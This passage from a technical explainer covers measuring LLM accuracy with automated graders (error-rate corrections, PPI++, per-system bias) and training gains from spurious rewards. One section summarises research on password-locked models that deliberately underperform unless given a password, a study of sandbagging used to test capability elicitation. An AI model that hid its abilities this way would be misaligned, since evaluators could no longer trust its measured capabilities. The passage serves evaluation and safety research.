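The parse-failure bounds assume that the grader's other verdicts are correct. To test this assumption, people have to label a random sample of outputs as right or wrong without seeing the grader's verdicts. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives estimates of the grader's sensitivity, *a*, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, *b*, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

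Write *A* for the system's true accuracy, as before. The grader gives points to a share *a* of the right answers and a share 1 − *b* of the wrong ones, so the observed score is

*S* = *aA* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *A*)

Collecting the terms in *A* gives *S* = (*a* + *b* − 1)*A* + 1 − *b*, and therefore

*A* = (*S* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to judges. Suppose X answers 200 more questions drawn from the same pool, and people find 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The grader accepts 144 of the right answers and rejects 38 of the wrong ones, so *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.95. With X's score rounded to 0.70,

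*A* = (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.85 ≈ 0.765

The grader withheld about 7.6 points that X had earned and gave it about 1.2 that it hadn't.

This grader's two errors cancel when *A* = (1 − *b*) / (2 − *a* − *b*), which is one third in this case. On average, its scores are too high for systems below that point and too low for systems above it. The grader also multiplies differences between systems by *a* + *b* − 1, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5.

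### How certain the corrected score is

The correction adds uncertainty, because *a* and *b* are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy as

[*S*(1 − *S*)/*n* + (1 − *A*)² *b*(1 − *b*)/*m₀* + *A*² *a*(1 − *a*)/*m₁*] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of graded outputs, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the labelled sample. For X, this gives 76.5 percent with an uncertainty of 5.7 points either way. The raw score of 70 percent has an uncertainty of only 2.8 points, but its interval, 67.2 to 72.8, leaves out the best estimate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, the corrected 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

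With the 200 labels alone, the evaluator can estimate X's accuracy at 80 percent, give or take 5.5 points, which is about as precise as the corrected score. Lee and colleagues found the same thing with real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. So a judge that is cheap to run may still not save much human labelling.

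A method called PPI++ uses both kinds of data more efficiently. It starts from the accuracy in the labelled sample and adjusts it if the grader's score on that sample differs from its score on the other outputs:

*A* ≈ (labelled accuracy) + *λ* × (*S* − grader's score on the labelled sample)

The weight *λ* depends on how closely the grader's verdicts track the labels. For X, the grader gave points to 146 of the 200 labelled outputs, or 73 percent, so the sample was probably a little easy. With *λ* at its best value of about 0.57, the estimate is 0.80 + 0.57 × (0.70 − 0.73), or 78.3 percent, with an uncertainty of about 4 points. The estimates of 76.5, 80 and 78.3 percent are compatible with one another but not with treating 70 percent as the true score.

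The disagreement over which method to use is about what stays the same between the labelled outputs and the rest. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan-Gladen formula because it still works when the labelled outputs come from an easier or harder set, provided *a* and *b* don't change. If the labels had come from a system that is right half the time, the grader would score that system at 47.5 percent. The basic form of prediction-powered inference, from which PPI++ developed, would then add the 2.5-point difference to X's score, giving 72.5 percent, which is 4 points too low. The formula loses this advantage if the grader makes different errors on different systems.

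Several other things can make the formula fail:

- If *a* + *b* is close to 1, the grader's verdicts carry almost no information. With *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.45, a change of one point in the score moves the corrected accuracy by 20 points. If *a* + *b* equals 1, the formula divides by zero.
- A score below 1 − *b* gives a negative accuracy. With X's error rates, a system that scored 3 percent would have a corrected accuracy of −2.4 percent. The evaluator can report zero, but should take the result as a sign that the rates are uncertain or don't apply.
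- The human labels may be wrong. The formula treats them as the truth, so it corrects the grader toward whatever mistakes the labellers share.
- The error rates may have changed since the labelling, for instance because a provider updated the judge.

Some graders give partial credit, so two error rates can't describe them. RAND reports average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for judges that grade with rubrics, and its best judge did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts. With an average error of that size, the overall score could be fairly accurate, if the judge is too generous about as often as it is too harsh, or it could be badly biased. A regression can distinguish these cases.

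*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a regression that estimates the quality of the systems and the habits of the graders together. Each score depends on a term for the system that produced the answer, a term for the grader, and an interaction between them, which measures how much the grader favours or disfavours that system. Suppose people give system X an average of 7 out of 10 and system Y an average of 6, while a judge gives X an 8 and Y a 5. The judge's overall average is the same as the people's, so comparing overall averages would show no bias. The interaction shows that the judge scores X one point higher than people do and Y one point lower.

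The same model can include the length of each answer or the difficulty of each question. It also gives a range for every effect, so an evaluator can decide in advance what size of bias is small enough to ignore. Dubois and colleagues use simulated data, so their examples show that the method can find these kinds of bias but not how common the biases are.

### Compare the error rates between systems

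Even under uniform rules, error rates can differ between systems. Suppose two systems both have a true accuracy of 0.80 and the grader's specificity is 0.97 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.98 for one and 0.85 for the other. Their scores are

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.790

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.686

A leaderboard would show a lead of 10.4 points between equally good systems.

Correcting both scores with the same average error rates widens the gap. With the average sensitivity of 0.915, the formula gives 0.859 and 0.741, a gap of 11.8 points. The formula divides every difference by *a* + *b* − 1, which restores a difference that the grader shrank but also enlarges one that the grader created. Only correcting each score with its own error rates brings both estimates back to 0.80.

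Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. He compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points. A negative number means Qwen appears to be ahead.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
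|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the raw scores put it well behind and the shared correction put it further behind. The 95 percent interval for the shared correction ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so an evaluator would have been confident of the wrong answer. Using separate error rates gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead, and the true value fell just below the interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

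The biology judge was very poor. Its *a* + *b* − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's; a value of 0 would mean that its verdicts carried no information. Many evaluations use better judges, so this case shows only what can happen. It also shows that an evaluator can anticipate such a problem, because the judge's error rates alone were reason enough not to trust the comparison.

The mathematics result is more worrying for ordinary work because the judge's quality was moderate for both models, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. An evaluator might reasonably have used the same error rates for both models, and would then have reported a lead for Qwen when there was practically none. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in error rates as necessary but not sufficient for sharing them.

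Estimating the grader's rates separately for each system takes more labels. To tell a sensitivity of 0.98 from one of 0.85, an evaluator needs roughly 80 right answers from each system. The difference is then about three times its standard error. With 20 right answers from each, the difference would be only one and a half times its standard error, which could easily be chance. If the systems are right 80 percent of the time, getting 80 right answers from each requires labelling about 100 of its outputs.

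In the running example, suppose people also label 200 of Y's outputs and find that *a* and *b* are both 0.96. Y's corrected accuracy is then (0.730 + 0.96 − 1) / 0.92, or 75.0 percent, give or take about 4 points, compared with 76.5 percent for X. The correction removes Y's lead of 2.6 points, but the corrected difference is uncertain by about 7 points either way, which is too much to say that X is better.

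### Why there is no single percentage

There are several reasonable ways to calculate what percentage of a score is due to the grader, and they give different answers. For X, false credit and missed credit add up to 8.8 points, but they partly cancel, so the score is only 6.5 points too low. Under the same grader, a system with a true accuracy of one third would have a net error of zero, although the grader would misjudge 6.7 percent of its answers. The 6.2-point spread across graders depends on the evaluator's choice of those four graders.

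The grader's effect also depends on how the evaluator uses the verdicts. Suppose an agent reports 90 percent confidence on each task and succeeds on 90 percent of them, which is perfect calibration. If the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of the successes, the agent appears to succeed on 81 percent and looks overconfident. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes this problem on τ-bench. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, agents' measured ability to predict their own success improved in almost every case.

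Some lost points also can't be divided between the model and the grader. When X leaves out the marker and the extractor doesn't look anywhere else, both cause the loss, since a different model or a different extractor would have prevented it. Whether to count the loss against X depends on whether the evaluator meant to measure format compliance, and no statistical method can determine that.

### What to publish

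Official guidance covers much of the record an auditor would need. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced a draft of voluntary practices, with comments open until March 2026. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft covers documenting an evaluation's settings, testing how sensitive results are to them, and qualifying claims. It suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each question as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

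In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and to keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's. It also tells them to record the model version, the provider, the scoring configuration and the exact version of the code. The UK AI Security Institute adds that evaluators have to establish a judge's reliability for the specific task, because good agreement with people on one benchmark doesn't show that the judge is reliable on another.

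Verma also wants evaluators to publish the exact extraction rule and say how it treats number formats, multiple candidate answers and missing answers. Fiedler's checklist includes saying whether a score is raw or corrected, which error rates the correction used, and whether the systems shared them. Evaluators should also say what an interval covers. A second NIST document, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions, and estimates of the second are always less certain. NIST uses 22 models and three benchmarks to illustrate a regression method for estimating accuracy on similar questions.

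Neither the Network's guide nor Fiedler's checklist includes a removal test, although the test needs no human labels and can reveal a grader that accepts nearly everything. Both also omit bounds for parse failures, which take almost no work to calculate once the evaluator has counted the failures.

Publishing every output has a drawback, because future models may train on the answers. For a private benchmark, an evaluator can publish the verdicts under question numbers and show the outputs only to auditors. The rest of the record fits in a short table, filled in here for X and Y:

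| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main grader | Code version; text after `ANSWER:`; judge P's version and prompt; missing answers count as wrong |
| Scores under all four graders | X 69.8 to 76.0%, Y 72.1 to 74.1%; the order depends on the extractor |
| Removal test on X | Nothing 0%, full stop 0.6%, shuffled 2.1%, generic 1.1% |
| Parse failures | X 12%, so 70.4 to 82.4%; Y 3%, so 73.0 to 76.0% |
| Human labels | 200 per system; labellers did not see the verdicts |
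| Sensitivity and specificity | X 0.90 and 0.95, Y 0.96 and 0.96 |
| Corrected accuracy | X 76.5 ± 5.7%, Y 75.0 ± 4.2%; separate error rates |
| Supported claim | Both systems answer roughly three quarters of such questions correctly; the data don't show which is better |
| Files | Every verdict, the stored outputs, the judge's logs and the human labels |

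## Telling learned skill from learned format after training

Developers use graders to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Training on a grader's reward teaches a model whatever earns that reward, including the answer format the grader expects. Suppose that before this training, a model solves 70 of 100 problems but writes `ANSWER:` in only 42 of those solutions. A strict grader that requires the marker gives it 42 percent. If training only makes the model use the marker every time, its score rises to 70 percent, although it solves no more problems than before. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites a real case in which developers at Xiaomi noticed that the first training steps mainly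 adapted their model to the function that extracts answers.

### Untrained models that scored too low

A training gain is the difference between two scores, so an error in the starting score distorts it as much as an error in the final score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the score each paper reported for its starting model with the developer's official figures or with standardised tests such as those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. The ordinary remedies they list are a suitable answer format, better parsing, the recommended sampling settings, the same output limit, and a few worked examples in the prompt.

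The training may still have helped, because the scores came from different set-ups and a better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too. To find out, researchers would have to run both models under the same conditions. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual outputs.

The error can be large. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that many of these papers train, on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 50.6 percent with the chat format and 72.2 percent without it. The instruction-tuned version, which had already learned the chat format, scored 82.2 percent with it and 83.6 percent without it.

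### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the same model with rewards that contained less and less information about the right answer. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain after training (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
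| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside `\boxed{}` | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers may help because many of them are nearly right, and because an output must contain a readable answer to earn the reward. It is harder to explain why assigning rewards by coin toss would help.

The results depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, also gained from most of the rewards. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct answers, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct only with informative rewards. The results also depended on how new the questions were. On AIME 2025, a competition held after all these models came out, the rewards other than correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

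Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit of writing Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65 percent of its solutions, although it could not run it. It was right in 60.9 percent of those solutions and in 28.0 percent of the others. Training raised the share with code above 90 percent under every uninformative reward, including the coin toss. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

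Random rewards can strengthen a habit even though, on average, they push each answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in the training method (GRPO) that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved more than 20 percent from its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 would meet the upper limit at 1.02, which no probability can reach, while a token with a probability of 0.02 meets it at 0.024. Likely tokens therefore have more room to rise, and the model drifts toward what it already tends to do.

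Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, object that clipping was active on at most 0.2 percent of tokens in their runs, and that scores often rose when they turned it off. They think random rewards help models that are already strong, because a model that is mostly right has fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Their calculation shows why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why its score goes up, since the average push toward right answers is still zero.

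A single training run is weak evidence either way. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised the score under one random seed and lowered it under another, while scores stayed flat under two training methods that follow the true average of the rewards.

Wu and colleagues suggest memorisation as the explanation. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a benchmark from May 2025. They then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, but with correct rewards the model outperformed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. This is good evidence that this kind of training can also teach a skill.

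### What the 2026 studies add

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern in a newer model. Rewarding incorrect answers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy substantially across six benchmarks, while accuracy stayed low for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2. The paper again attributes the gain to memorised test questions.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic problems, so memorization can't fully explain the gains they found. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general training and one from slightly later, after training on more selective data had begun. They trained both on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, 16 times. With answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Everything else was the same, so the difference must come from the model being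 trained.

The best runs show larger gains, and one went from 13.5 to 80.0 percent. But picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses the answer key, as pass@*k* does. The average gain in that group was 4.5 points.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, leaving nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to reason about a mathematics problem, the score on real problems still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in one run. Without the instruction, no measurement went above 23 percent. The instruction also asked for the answer after four hash signs, so some of this gain may come from learning the format.

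The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Evaluators don't need to settle it, though. A coin-toss reward contains no information about mathematics, so under every explanation the improvement comes from something the model already had, whether a habit, a memory or an unused ability. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues concluded that such gains on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

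### Splitting a gain

An evaluator can split a training gain by measuring both models three times. Let *U* and *T* be the scores of the untrained and trained models under the original grader. Grading the same stored outputs with a tolerant extractor gives *U′* and *T′*. The evaluator then adds a few worked examples of the answer format to both models' prompts, runs them again, and grades the new outputs with the tolerant extractor, which gives *U″* and *T″*. The original gain is the sum of three parts:

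*T* − *U* = [(*T* − *U*) − (*T′* − *U′*)] + [(*T′* − *U′*) − (*T″* − *U″*)] + (*T″* − *U″*)

The first bracket is the part due to extraction, the second is the part a few examples could have supplied without training, and the last term is the remainder. The examples should be easy problems from another topic, so they show the format but not how to solve the test questions.

The first step is worth doing even when the extractor is accurate. *Same Answer, New Box* points out that an accurate extractor can still produce part of a gain if the two models write their answers in different places.

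Published figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B allow a rough version of this calculation. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts, one of which was Latin placeholder text unrelated to mathematics. The last column is the score divided by the share of readable outputs, which assumes that unreadable outputs scored 0.

| Prompt | Readable outputs (%) | Score (%) | Score on readable outputs (%) |
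|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 78.9 | 49.4 | 62.6 |
| "Math Problem:" | 72.1 | 55.8 | 77.4 |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 85.4 | 63.2 | 74.0 |
| From *A Sober Look* | 93.1 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| Latin placeholder text | 84.1 | 68.8 | 81.8 |

Under the default prompt, 21.1 percent of the untrained model's outputs were unreadable, so its true accuracy was between 49.4 and 70.5 percent. Training with correct answers raised the score to 78.5 percent, and training with the coin toss raised it to 70.8 percent. If all outputs were readable after training, the gain measured with a tolerant extractor would be between 8.0 and 29.1 points for correct answers and between 0.3 and 21.4 points for the coin toss.

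Extraction can't fully explain the scores, because the "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable outputs than the default and still scored higher, so the second step matters too. Wu and colleagues' score without the chat format, 72.2 percent, can stand in for a run with worked examples, since it also measures what the model could do without training. Against that baseline, 6.3 of the 29.1 points gained from correct rewards remain. None of the gain from the coin toss remains, because the trained model scores 1.4 points below the untrained one.

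The 6.3-point remainder is uncertain. The two scores come from different laboratories, although their baselines with the chat format are close (49.4 and 50.6 percent). Treating the scores as independent tests of 500 questions gives a margin of error of about 5.3 points either way. The trained model might also have scored higher without the chat format, which would make the remainder larger. The model had probably memorised some of these problems, so the remainder may not reflect skill. A careful evaluator would run both models on new problems and train a third copy with rewards for format alone as a control.

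### Training a model to find out what it can do

Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities use the same effect deliberately. If a model does badly on a test because it ignores the format, refuses or doesn't try, a little training may bring out an ability that prompting didn't.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested fine-tuning on models trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations, without the password, brought performance close to the unlocked level on every task except writing critiques of code. Four demonstrations worked almost as well as 512, and their quality mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from a weaker model made the locked model better than that weaker model but did not restore the locked model's full ability. The paper notes that this weakens conclusions from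 tests such as Anthropic's in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score after such training may only mean that the demonstrations were poor.

The opposite mistake is to train a model until it has learned the task and then report that it had the ability all along. Hewitt and Liang had the same worry about probes. Researchers haven't agreed on how much data or computing separates revealing an ability from teaching it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions of the distinction. Mao and colleagues define a model's "reachability" as the highest average performance that permitted kinds of training can produce within a stated budget.

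The amount of information in the training signal is a rough guide to whether a model learned a skill or only a format. A thousand right-or-wrong rewards carry at most 1,000 bits about the answers, and random rewards carry none. Four demonstrations can show a format and a style of working, but they can hardly teach a model chemistry it doesn't know. The guide fails when a task depends on one missing fact, because a single demonstration can supply it. Evaluators should therefore check that the demonstrations don't contain anything the test questions ask for.

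A score that jumps after a few examples and then levels off, as with the locked models, suggests that the model already had the ability, while a score that keeps climbing with more data suggests that the model learned it in training. Another check is to give the same training to a model that probably lacks the ability. Mao and colleagues had two versions of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5 percent on synthetic arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5 percent and the best run of the other 55 percent. Neither the training data nor the original scores can explain that difference.

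The distinction matters little for some safety decisions. If anyone can download a model and give it a dangerous ability with an afternoon's training, the danger is much the same whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. In that case, an evaluator should base the training budget on what a plausible attacker could spend. The distinction matters more when users can only prompt the model.

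### Whether learning a format is a gain in capability

Chandak and colleagues think a model that has mainly learned to handle the evaluation format hasn't gained the reasoning ability people hoped for. A few examples in the prompt would have had the same effect without any training. On this view, the published gains mostly correct a faulty baseline.

Still, a model that reliably finishes its work and puts the answer where the user can find it is more useful than one that doesn't. *Position* (2025), a paper about testing base models, also argues that a base model continues text plausibly and isn't trying to be correct. It may write "C" and then explain, as a textbook might, why C is a common mistake. Training it to commit to an answer therefore changes what it does as well as how it formats its output.

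Both views are right about different claims. Someone who will use the model with a fixed prompt should count the whole gain, while someone who wants to know whether training improved its mathematics should count only the part that isn't due to formatting. Changing the required format can show which kind of formatting skill the model learned. A model trained to put answers in `\boxed{}` has learned something general about following instructions if it also writes `ANSWER:` when asked, but has learned only one grader's format if it keeps using `\boxed{}`.
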